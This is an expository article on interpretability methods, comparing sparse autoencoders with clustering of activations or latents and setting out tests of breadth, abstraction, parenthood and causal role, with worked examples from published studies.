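# Do clusters of activations capture higher-level features than sparse autoencoders?

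## Sparse autoencoders, clusters and the claim at issue

Sparse autoencoders and cluster analysis are two ways of breaking the internal activity of a neural network into parts that a person can describe. Both are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its output. These networks are mostly language models, which read a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. At each layer, the model computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. Most work on this subject uses activations from the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. In a model of ordinary size, such a vector has a few thousand entries, and their meaning is not apparent from their values.

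Single neurons are poor units of description because they rarely have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions, so it gives each feature a direction that overlaps with others.

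### How several features fit into one dimension

Overlapping features can still be recovered accurately when they are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two independent features each take the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network keeps only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. Reading a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second fails only when both are present, which happens with probability p². If each feature occurs on 1% of inputs, this rule recovers about 99% of the variance of each. The best linear rule recovers half, however rare the features are.

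So rare features can share dimensions, as long as whatever reads them applies a nonlinear step. The two directions in the toy case are known in advance, but nobody knows which features a trained language model has, how many there are, or even whether all of them are directions. A method has to estimate them from activations.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that makes this estimate. It rebuilds each activation **x** as a bias plus a weighted sum of learned directions:

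$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The formula on the left is the decoder, and the formula on the right is the encoder. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with a vector **w**ᵢ, adds a bias, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. Each unit i, with its strength fᵢ and decoder direction **d**ᵢ, is a latent, and the full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. Many papers call latents "features", but the distinction matters here because it is usually unclear whether a latent corresponds to a feature of the model.

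F is much larger than the number of dimensions, so countless combinations of directions would rebuild the same activation equally well. Sparsity picks among them. The loss that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised has a term for each demand:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\Big]$$

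The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation. The sum is the L1 penalty, which increases with the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of **d**ᵢ because training could otherwise bring it nearly to zero by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

An L1 penalty charges for strength as well as for the number of active latents, so it pushes strengths below their proper values. Top-k autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty. In the notation of Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder becomes

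$$h(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathbf{W}_{enc}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{pre})\big)$$

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The number of latents active on one activation, written L0, is then a choice and no longer a by-product of λ. The idea goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), long before anyone applied it to large language models.

The best-known early results at scale came in May 2024, when Templeton's group at Anthropic trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-sized model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the latents never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. The three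 dictionaries were trained with older methods, but they are still the standard example of what happens when a dictionary grows.

### Splitting and absorption

Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the dictionary of 1 million latents. It was replaced by two in the dictionary of 4 million and by eleven in the dictionary of 34 million, all close to the original in direction and each more specific. This is called feature splitting, and nothing in the SAE marks the eleven latents as belonging together. The larger dictionaries also had latents for new concepts, such as a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

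The fragments may sometimes be finer concepts that the model distinguishes, but a result by Makelov and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues recount, shows that splitting can occur without such structure. The data came from an equal mixture of two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. Even so, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents, for penalty weights up to about 7. A clustering method set to find two groups would have a good chance of finding exactly those two clouds if they are far enough apart, and this is roughly the hope behind using clusters.

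Absorption does more damage because it is harder to see. It arises when one feature implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. But it did not fire on the token "short". A latent specific to that word fired instead. Its decoder direction was only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that concept.

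That component affected the model's output. The model's preference for the correct first letter dropped far more when the researchers removed the "short" latent at this token than when they removed any other latent. After they took the "starts with S" part out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

Training produces this result because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, both present at strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct the activation with a penalty of 2. One latent pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs it equally well, with a penalty equal to the length of that sum, √2 or about 1.41. The "starts with S" latent must then switch off on this word, or the reconstruction would include its direction twice. In a top-k SAE, which limits the number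 of active latents, using one latent instead of two frees a slot for another. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a broader one, the broader feature's latent did not activate when the narrower feature was present.

This does happen, but how often is less certain. Chanin's group found it in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and *SAEBench* (2025) adds that the broad latent often keeps firing weakly instead of going silent. But the measured rates, which average up to about 0.35 per dictionary, depend on three thresholds set by hand and cover only one task, first-letter spelling, as Shi and colleagues point out.

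Two possible remedies still use SAEs. One is to train a smaller dictionary, but a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features tends to merge correlated features into one latent, which is called hedging. A broad-looking latent from a small SAE may therefore be a blend of features rather than a single concept. The better remedy is a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested portions of one dictionary to each reconstruct the activation alone, so the early latents cannot depend on later, more specialized ones. On Gemma-2-2B, this cut first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at equal sparsity, while variance explained fell by two percentage points. An argument for clusters based on SAEs fragmenting broad concepts therefore has to address Matryoshka SAEs as well as the dictionaries of 2024.

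### Clusters, and the claim

Cluster analysis starts from a different picture, in which activations lie in groups and the group is the unit. The standard algorithm, k-means, begins with K provisional centres, assigns every activation to the nearest one, and then moves each centre to the mean of the activations assigned to it. It repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing:

$$c(\mathbf{x}) = \arg\min_j \|\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_j\|_2, \qquad \boldsymbol{\mu}_j = \frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in C_j}\mathbf{x}$$

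Here Cⱼ is the set of activations in cluster j, and its mean **μ**ⱼ is the centroid.

The claim at issue is that decoding activations through clusters yields higher-level features than decoding them through single latents. "Higher-level" might mean broader, more abstract, or closer to the variables the model computes with, and the claim could be true in one of these senses and false in another.

Researchers have used clustering for this in three ways. The first leaves a trained SAE unchanged and groups its latents, for example by the angles between their decoder directions. The second clusters the activations themselves and treats each centroid as a concept vector, as *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) does in a comparison that also includes SAE directions. The third gives each cluster its own decoder, so that an activation is described by a nearby centroid and a few directions of variation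 that apply only in that neighbourhood. The main example is the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) that Shafran, Ronen and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B in *From Directions to Regions* (2026).

Clustering and sparse autoencoders overlap. K-means amounts to a sparse code with one active latent, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses a top-k SAE with a small dictionary and a low k to cluster sentences by the kind of reasoning in them.

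There are decent reasons to expect the claim to hold at least sometimes. If eleven San Francisco latents point in similar directions, grouping them should recover something like the concept of San Francisco. Shafran and colleagues argue more generally that some concepts occupy a curved or multi-dimensional part of activation space, and that an SAE splits such a concept across many directions without relating them to one another, so the analyst has to guess which belong together. A region with its own local directions keeps those directions together.

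The main reason to doubt the claim is that each activation combines many features. A method that represents activations as sums of directions needs only ten directions for ten independent yes-or-no features. A method that assigns each activation to a single cluster needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, centroids to tell the same combinations apart, and with fewer it must merge some of them. Which distinctions survive then depends on what varies most in the data, and these may not be the ones a person would call high-level. Some of the MFA regions are very narrow, such as one for the word "in" in varying contexts.

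Some single latents also capture higher-level features. Templeton and colleagues describe one that fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but does not fire on typos in English prose. When they set it to a high value on correct code, Claude produced an error message. A cluster-based method has to improve on latents like this one as well as on low-level ones.

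### Why a readable cluster is not yet evidence about the model

Suppose a clustering run produces a group of activations that all come from passages about grief. The label "grief" is then a hypothesis about what the group does in the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description and validation. Clustering is the decomposition and the label is the description, so the hypothesis still needs validation before it can support the claim that the model has a concept of grief.

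The label also can't settle the matter because it is based only on the text that activates the cluster. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) observes that interpretations of SAE latents have the same basis, which is independent of any influence the latent has on behaviour. The paper adopts a two-part criterion from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept occurs in the input and if changing that part changes the role the concept plays in the output. A readable cluster is evidence only for the first condition.

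This mistake is, if anything, easier to make with clusters than with latents. K-means returns K groups from any data, even data with no natural groups. Text has topics, and activations carry a great deal of information about the text, so we should expect coherent clusters whether or not the model computes with those topics. Even a large cluster of latents can represent something the model hardly uses. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents in the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction. Replacing the component along that direction with values from other inputs, at every token after the first, barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations had only two latents in the same neighbourhood. High scores do little to rule out the mistake, since SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their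 random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Showing that a model uses a cluster requires an intervention that removes or alters what the cluster contributes, and a measurement of how the output changes. A single striking demonstration is weak evidence, however. Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's steering experiments using Llama 3.1 and openly available SAEs. They reproduced the basic effect, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context.

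## Deciding what higher-level means before measuring it

"Higher-level" can mean several things, so before looking at any clusters, an analyst should choose one meaning and decide what result would count against clusters being higher-level in that sense.

In practice, "higher-level" has four senses. Breadth is the share of tokens that a feature covers. Abstraction means that the feature stays active when the wording or language changes, and stays inactive when a token that usually signals the meaning appears without it. Parenthood means that the feature is active whenever one of its narrower features is. Role means that the model's later computation depends on the feature as a single variable.

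### Breadth

Measuring breadth only requires counting the share of tokens on which a latent fires, or the share that fall in a cluster. But average breadth follows from settings that the analyst chose, so a difference in average breadth between clusters and latents isn't evidence about the model. If K clusters divide up the tokens, their average breadth is 1/K on any data. For an SAE, the average is L0 divided by the number of latents. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs with 65,536 latents and an average L0 of 128, so the average latent covered about 0.2% of tokens. A k-means run with 500 clusters has the same average breadth, and a run with 50 clusters has ten times as much.

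Individual features can also be broad for uninteresting reasons. A latent for the word "the" would cover roughly 5% of English text. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent in an SAE for OpenAI's GPT-2 small that fires on 20% of tokens and has no readable meaning. So breadth works best as a control, with clusters compared to latents of similar breadth to see whether the clusters are higher-level in one of the other senses.

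### Abstraction

A feature that only looks abstract can fire when the concept is absent and fail to fire when it is present. For example, a latent that detects the word "wait" will seem to track backtracking, where a text abandons one plan and tries another, because the word often appears at such points. But the latent will also fire on a request to wait by the entrance, and it won't fire when someone turns back from a blocked road without using the word.

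Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for both failures. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents whose activation differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text, and inserted a few of each latent's strongest tokens into ordinary text. They measured the response with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. They called a latent "token-driven" if it had a significant shift of at least 0.8, and "context-dependent" if the shift was below 0.2 or not statistically significant. Between 45% and 90% of the latents had a significant shift of at least 0.2, but in the main experiments 23% to 66% were token-driven.

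For the context-dependent latents, a language model searched for counterexamples over up to ten rounds. Some were non-reasoning texts that pushed the latent above half of its maximum on reasoning text. Others were paraphrases that kept the reasoning but brought the latent below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 latents examined qualified as a reasoning feature. This is good evidence against the label, but almost any feature might fail a test that needs only a handful of counterexamples, and because no latent passed, we can't tell whether a good feature could. A version of the test for clusters should include a concept that ought to pass, and should report how much activation survives a typical paraphrase as well as the verdict.

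Ma's group also gives a reason to expect that SAEs favour cues. Suppose every reasoning passage adds a fixed cue direction at strength 1, plus a varied part of about the same length, spread at random over 100 other directions, so that each has a strength of around 0.1. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 lowers every strength by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while at most about 5% of the varied part's squared length remains. Clusters can have the same problem, because in this model the varied part averages to zero over many passages, so the centroid of a cluster of reasoning passages would contain only the cue.

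The amount of text a method processes at once also affects how abstract its features are, and this can easily be mistaken for an effect of clustering. Wang and colleagues trained one SAE on average activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and another on single tokens, both on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. In a blinded test of 1,000 random latents from each, a latent passed if at least six of ten strongly activating contexts shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. The pass rate was 34.8% for the chunk SAE and 17.2% for the token SAE. After the researchers removed the cue words for backtracking, the chunk SAE still detected 66% of it, while the token-level SAEs detected under 5%. Neither result involves clusters, so an analyst who compares clusters of sentence averages with token-level latents could see a similar gain even if the clustering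 contributed nothing.

Translation is another test. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reproduce texts in English, French and Spanish that activate a latent for the Byzantine Empire. This example shows that a latent can respond to the same subject across languages, but it is little evidence of how common this is. One could measure a feature's consistency across languages by translating its strongest contexts and recording how much of the activation remains.

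A quicker way to screen latents is to measure how each one's activation is spread over the tokens of the vocabulary. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) uses the entropy of this distribution, which is zero for a latent that fires on only one token. According to the paper, entropy is not a direct measure of abstractness. For example, a latent for a list of unrelated words would also have high entropy.

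### Feature nonlocality

Paraphrase tests need a language model to write the paraphrases, and injection tests need suitable text to inject into. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose a measure that needs neither. They ask how widely a latent's activation depends on the preceding text. Let z(T) be the activation of the latent at token T, and **x**ₜ the input embedding (the vector that enters the network) at an earlier position t or at T itself. Then

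$$J(t)=\left\|\frac{\partial z(T)}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}\right\|_2^2,\qquad p(t)=\frac{J(t)}{\sum_{t'\le T}J(t')},\qquad H=-\sum_{t\le T}p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

J(t) is the latent's sensitivity to a small change at position t, and p(t) is that position's share of the total sensitivity. The nonlocality H is the entropy of p. It is 0 bits if all the influence comes from one token, 3 bits if eight tokens contribute equally, and 7 bits if 128 do.

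The computation takes three steps:

1. Run a corpus through the model and collect the events on which the latent fires most strongly, 32 by default.
2. For each event, take the 128 tokens up to and including the firing token, and compute the gradients with a backward pass.
3. Calculate H for each event and average over the events.

Lin and colleagues omit the special token that normally opens a sequence from their windows. They also exclude each window's first position from the distribution, because models tend to attend to it whatever the text. Both choices affect the values, so absolute values from studies with other conventions are not comparable.

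At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a latent for the name Robert scores about 1 bit, while one for relative clauses scores about 3 and one for expressions of uncertainty scores about 5. The typical score rises over the first half of the network and then levels off, so comparisons should stay within one layer. Scores also depend on the corpus. For 2,000 latents in Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlations between scores on encyclopedia articles, school mathematics and Python code ranged from 0.71 to 0.92. In Llama-3-8B, the average correlations were only 0.40 to 0.61 depending on the layer, and 0.53 to 0.67 after correction for sampling noise. Qwen3-8B's correlations fell between those of the other two models.

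To check whether nonlocality tracks abstraction, Lin's group repeated Ma's injection test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They used 100 latents that fire more on reasoning text. Across four layers, nonlocality had a rank correlation of −0.39 to −0.46 with the response to injected tokens. When a context-dependent latent was paired at random with a token-driven one, the context-dependent latent had the higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These pairs leave out the intermediate latents, which are presumably harder to tell apart. The class averages differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 bits on a scale that runs to 7.

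The paraphrase test gave a weaker result. Each latent's score was the share of its activation that remained after paraphrasing, minus the share that remained after randomly shuffling the same tokens. This score had a rank correlation of 0.27 with nonlocality across 96 latents. So nonlocality can help compare many clusters with many latents, but it is too noisy to classify a single feature.

Reach and abstraction are also different. A latent that fires on the word for "dog" in a dozen languages would be fairly abstract but almost entirely local. A feature could also depend on a hundred tokens of context and detect only that the text is inside a table. Automatic descriptions don't distinguish reach from abstraction. Lin and colleagues list three latents whose descriptions all concern conditional or uncertain language, but their nonlocality values are about 1.4, 3.2 and 5.1 bits.

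The published measure is for latents, though Lin and colleagues note that it extends to any linear subspace. Membership of a k-means cluster is all or nothing, so it has no useful gradient. A reasonable substitute for z is the margin by which the nearest centroid **μ**₁ beats the runner-up **μ**₂:

$$m(\mathbf{x})=\|\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_2\|_2^2-\|\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_1\|_2^2=2\,\mathbf{x}\cdot(\boldsymbol{\mu}_1-\boldsymbol{\mu}_2)+\text{constant}$$

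This is linear in the activation, like the input to an SAE latent before its ReLU. It would need the same validation that Lin's group gave to latents. It also wouldn't be a fair measure for clusters of sentence averages, because a sentence average depends on many tokens whatever it represents.

### Parenthood

A parent feature should be active whenever one of its children is, as "sport" should be whenever "tennis" is. Suppose a child fires on 1,000 tokens, and the candidate parent fires on 950 of these and on 10,000 tokens in all. Then

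$$P(\text{parent}\mid\text{child})=\frac{950}{1{,}000}=0.95,\qquad P(\text{child}\mid\text{parent})=\frac{950}{10{,}000}=0.095$$

The parent is nearly always active when the child is, but the child is active on only a small share of the parent's tokens. If both values were near 0.95, the two features would be near-duplicates. The low second value is acceptable because ten such children without overlap would together account for 95% of the parent's tokens. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) measure this combined share in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* and call it refinement frequency.

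How much a value of 0.95 tells us depends on how often the parent fires overall. This parent fires on 1% of the tokens in a million-token corpus, so 0.95 is 95 times the rate expected by chance. For a latent that fires on 95% of tokens, 0.95 would be no higher than chance.

A high value can mislead even when it is well above chance. The GPT-2 latent that fires on 20% of tokens scored as a perfect parent of many readable latents, although it shared no meaning with them. Cao and colleagues also found a latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", that fired whenever a latent for political words like "Republican" did. It fired only weakly on those words, but the test counted any activation above zero. To fix this, they train a linear probe (a simple classifier) to detect when the child fires, and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with the probe's direction.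 The political latent no longer counts as a child of the time latent, because the time latent's direction barely aligns with the probe's.

A method can also build the implication in. Grandien and colleagues compared several kinds of SAE on image encoders, including H-SAE, which has an explicit hierarchy that forces parents and children to fire together. H-SAE scored well on co-activation, but its children were mostly no more specific than their parents. Because the comparison used image encoders, its numbers may not carry over to text.

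This problem is worse for clusters. In a tree of nested clusters, P(parent given child) is 1 by construction, because every member of the small cluster belongs to the large one. In a flat clustering, it is 0 for any two clusters, because a token can belong to only one. A fair test has to pair a cluster with features from another method. For example, one could test whether SAE latents for bereavement, funerals and mourning imply membership in the previous section's grief cluster. The analyst should pick the pairs on one set of text and score them on another, as Grandien's group did with images.

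A real parent can fail the test because of absorption, as the "starts with S" latent did on the word "short". *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) links absorption to dictionary size. In its model, small SAEs learn a whole family as one latent, medium ones learn parent-child combinations and lose the parent, and large ones learn the parent and the children separately. If this theory holds for language models, a cluster could look like a better parent than any latent in a medium-sized SAE but lose that advantage against a larger one.

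### Role

Testing whether a feature plays a particular role requires intervening on it and checking that the output changes as the feature's description predicts. The strictest version is the interchange intervention, which copies the feature's value on one input into the model's run on another. The claim fails if the predicted change doesn't occur. It also fails if only part of the feature causes the change, because then the whole feature isn't a single variable.

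Lin and colleagues report a case of this second kind. Earlier work had selected 25 latents to defend DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's refusals. Steering with all 25 raised the rate of safe responses to an unfamiliar attack from 51% to 89%. Twenty-one of the latents fired almost exclusively on the first token of the unwrapped request, and had a nonlocality of zero because there was no earlier text to depend on. Steering with these 21 gave 91%. Steering with the other four, which did respond to content, gave 50%, no better than leaving the model alone. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the group represents harmful intent. A random direction of the same length as the one for the 21 gave 63%, so disturbance alone accounts for some but not most of the effect.

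Features can have a large effect on behaviour without being abstract, and a group's label can misdescribe its effect. High nonlocality doesn't predict a latent's role well either. On a mathematics benchmark, the same model scored 91.1% when Lin and colleagues steered with its most nonlocal latents, 90.3% with its least nonlocal ones, and 90.1% with random ones. In other models, steering with the most nonlocal latents was not reliably better than not steering.

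### Three hard cases

Suppose a method finds a cluster of all nouns. The cluster is very broad, and words that activate narrower features, such as those for place names or plural nouns, should also belong to it. It might also pass a decent test of abstraction by including "run" in "a long run" and excluding it in "they run". But the model may not use the general category of nouns. For example, choosing the right verb form depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, and a cluster that contains both doesn't distinguish them. Only an intervention could show whether the model uses the cluster.

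A cluster for the word "in" in medical text is a harder case, and some MFA regions are about as narrow. Inserting "in" into a football report should not activate the cluster, so it passes a simple injection test. Its nonlocality could also be fairly high, because the medical context comes from the surrounding words. But a paraphrase that keeps the medical content and avoids "in" would fall outside the cluster. The cluster combines a word and a topic, so it would count as a child of both. It may still have a role, since the combination could help the model predict the next word.

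A cluster that merges cookery, tax law and chess would pass the tests of breadth, constancy and bare conditional probability, although nobody would call it a concept. If each topic covers 2% of tokens, the union covers 6%. The cluster stays active under paraphrase and translation as long as each of its parts does. Whenever a latent for one of the topics is active, the cluster is active too. It can be recognised by its children having nothing in common, which Grandien's group would detect as low similarity between siblings. Interventions should also have unrelated effects in the three kinds of text.

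Any method can produce such unions by using fewer clusters, and each merger increases breadth. Greater breadth therefore does not show that clusters capture higher-level features than sparse autoencoders unless the features are also higher-level in at least one of the other senses.

| Sense | Measure | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Share of tokens covered, reported with the number of clusters or latents | The clusters cover no more text than the competing latents |
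| Abstraction | Activation kept under paraphrase and translation, and response to injected cues; nonlocality as supporting evidence | Cue tokens alone switch the feature on, or a change of wording switches it off |
| Parenthood | P(parent given child) against chance, plus a check that the children share a meaning with the parent | Children often occur without the parent, or have nothing in common |
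| Role | Change in the output after an intervention on the feature | The predicted change does not occur, or one part of the feature produces all of it |

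## Grouping the latents of a trained sparse autoencoder

The cheapest way to get clusters is to keep a trained SAE as it is and group its latents, which requires no further training. The work takes five steps:

1. Choose which latents to include. Analysts often leave out those that fire very often or almost never.
2. Choose a measure of similarity between two latents, based either on the angle between their decoder directions or on how often they fire together.
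3. Build a graph with the latents as nodes, and connect each pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Some methods skip the threshold and keep the similarities as weights.
4. Split the graph into groups. The simplest rule takes connected components, so that two latents share a group if any path of links joins them. Spectral clustering and community detection look for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them.
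5. Read the text that activates each group, then remove or amplify the whole group and measure what happens to the output.

Choices in the first four steps can change the groups completely, and only the interventions in the fifth test whether the model uses them.

### Two kinds of similarity

Cosine similarity compares where two latents point:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)=\frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|_2}$$

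It is 1 for latents that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it requires only the SAE's weights. Co-activation compares when two latents fire, so it requires a corpus. Let nᵢ be the number of tokens on which latent i fires, nᵢⱼ the number on which i and j both fire, and N the total number of tokens. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared five measures based on such counts, including these three:

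$$\text{Jaccard}=\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i+n_j-n_{ij}},\qquad \text{overlap}=\frac{n_{ij}}{\min(n_i,n_j)},\qquad \phi=\frac{N n_{ij}-n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i(N-n_i)\,n_j(N-n_j)}}$$

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two latents when every activation counts as either 1 or 0. Three invented pairs in a corpus of a million tokens show how much the measures differ:

| Pair | Jaccard | Overlap | Phi |
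|---|---|---|---|
| Each fires on 1,000 tokens, 500 of them shared | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each fires on 1,000 tokens, none shared | 0 | 0 | −0.001 |
| The parent and child of the previous section: 10,000 and 1,000 tokens, 950 shared | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The parent-child pair matters most for a claim about higher-level features, but Jaccard and phi both rank it below two latents that share half their tokens. Both measures favour latents of similar breadth, so they are better at grouping siblings than at linking a narrow latent to a broad one. The overlap coefficient does link parent and child, but it also gives a high value to almost any latent paired with one that fires on nearly every token.

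Cosine similarity and co-activation differ most for mutually exclusive values of the same attribute, such as days of the week. Latents for Monday and Tuesday may well point in similar directions, because both include the model's general representation of weekdays, so cosine similarity would group them. But a token is rarely about both days, so the two latents almost never fire together. If each fires on 0.1% of tokens, their phi coefficient is about −0.001, close to the 0 expected of unrelated latents. Even a measure designed to detect exclusion needs a lot of text. Two independent latents with that firing rate would fire together about once in a million tokens, so finding no such case in a million tokens is only weak evidence that they exclude each other.

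Conversely, latents can fire together but point in unrelated directions. They may together represent one multi-dimensional concept, or their subjects may just tend to appear in the same texts, as tax and law do.

Co-activation also depends on the length of the text block used to measure it. Li et al. counted two latents as firing together if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. By that count, latents for Monday and Tuesday would probably co-occur often, since a text that mentions one day is likely to mention another. Longer blocks favour grouping latents by topic, so the groups can look more abstract because of block length alone, as with the chunk-level SAE in the previous section.

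### Decoder directions and the circle of weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known result from grouping decoder directions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They were looking for irreducible multi-dimensional features, which they defined as those that no rotation or shift can split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so they count as two features. A set of dog breeds with one direction each is also reducible, because only one breed is present at a time. A feature whose points are spread around a circle is irreducible.

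SAEs tend to represent a circle with many latents. Two latents could span its plane, but both would have to be active on nearly every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A large dictionary can instead spread latents around the circle, each active near its own position. If seven directions are evenly spaced in a plane, each has a cosine of 0.62 with its neighbours, −0.22 with the directions two steps away, and −0.90 with those three steps away. Grouping by connected components keeps the circle whole because each direction links to the next, whereas a rule that required every pair in a group to be similar would break it up.

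Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups. For each group, they ran text through the SAE, reconstructed the activations from that group's latents alone, and plotted the result along its main directions of variation. Three groups formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, arranged in order. The circle usually lay in the second and third directions, while the first reflected how strongly the feature was present.

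The researchers had 65,536 latents for Mistral 7B, an open model, which was too many for spectral clustering. They instead linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine below 0.5 and took the connected components, which gave about 2,700 groups. Some of these groups formed circles, including one for days and one for months. The representation of the weekend fell between Saturday and Sunday, and that of winter between December and January, an ordering that a list of separate latents, such as one for each of the seven days, would not have revealed.

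They then tested whether Mistral uses the circle, with prompts that ask, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly. At layer 8, the researchers located the circle in the plane from the cluster, moved the starting day to another position on it, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over the prompts. They then subtracted the output score of the answer for the new day from that of the original answer, so a negative value means the intervention worked. The average was −2.01. A plane fitted directly to activations with known days did slightly better, at −2.58. But at layer 6, the plane from the cluster still averaged −2.32, while the fitted plane averaged 0.03.

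This is good evidence for grouping, because the group corresponds to a seven-valued variable that the model computes with, and none of the seven day latents corresponds to that variable alone. Such successes are rare, though. The researchers inspected roughly 500 groups in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral, and found three clear cases in GPT-2 and two in Mistral. Finding a circle also does not guarantee that the model uses it. GPT-2 small has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as random guessing would get.

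Many latents do not belong to any dense group. HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense areas and labels the rest as noise, left more than 90% of latents unassigned at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 small, it assigned at most about 35%, and at only one layer. Some groups were easy to interpret, such as 17 latents for compass directions. Another group contained five latents for different senses of the word "side". They share only the word, so this group is less abstract than its members.

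### Groups that cosine similarity can miss

Days and months are examples of what Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call concept manifolds. These are curved, low-dimensional structures in which nearby points have similar meanings. The researchers found such structures for temperature, age, colour and several other concepts at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one:

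- In capture, a small fixed set of latents spans the whole structure, and all of them fire for every value.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own patch, and latents for different patches rarely fire together.
- In dilution, many redundant latents cover overlapping patches.

The SAEs did not achieve capture, which would be the most convenient outcome for an analyst. Bhalla and colleagues added latents one at a time to a reconstruction of each structure and measured how much of its variance the latents explained. The explained variance levelled off only after many more latents than the structure has dimensions, which indicates dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some tracked the last digit and so fired once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. A group for "year" therefore has to combine latents that fire in quite different patterns.

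To see which similarity measure would find such groups, the researchers used labelled data to choose three latents each for colours, days and temperature. The probability that one latent fires given that another does separated the three concepts clearly, and so did a measure from a statistical model described below. Cosine similarity and the correlation of activation strengths did not. The cosine result seems to conflict with the weekday groups that Engels found using the same measure. Perhaps the three latents chosen from a circle were not neighbours, and a chain can't form without the latents between them. Nine latents are too few to settle which measure is best.

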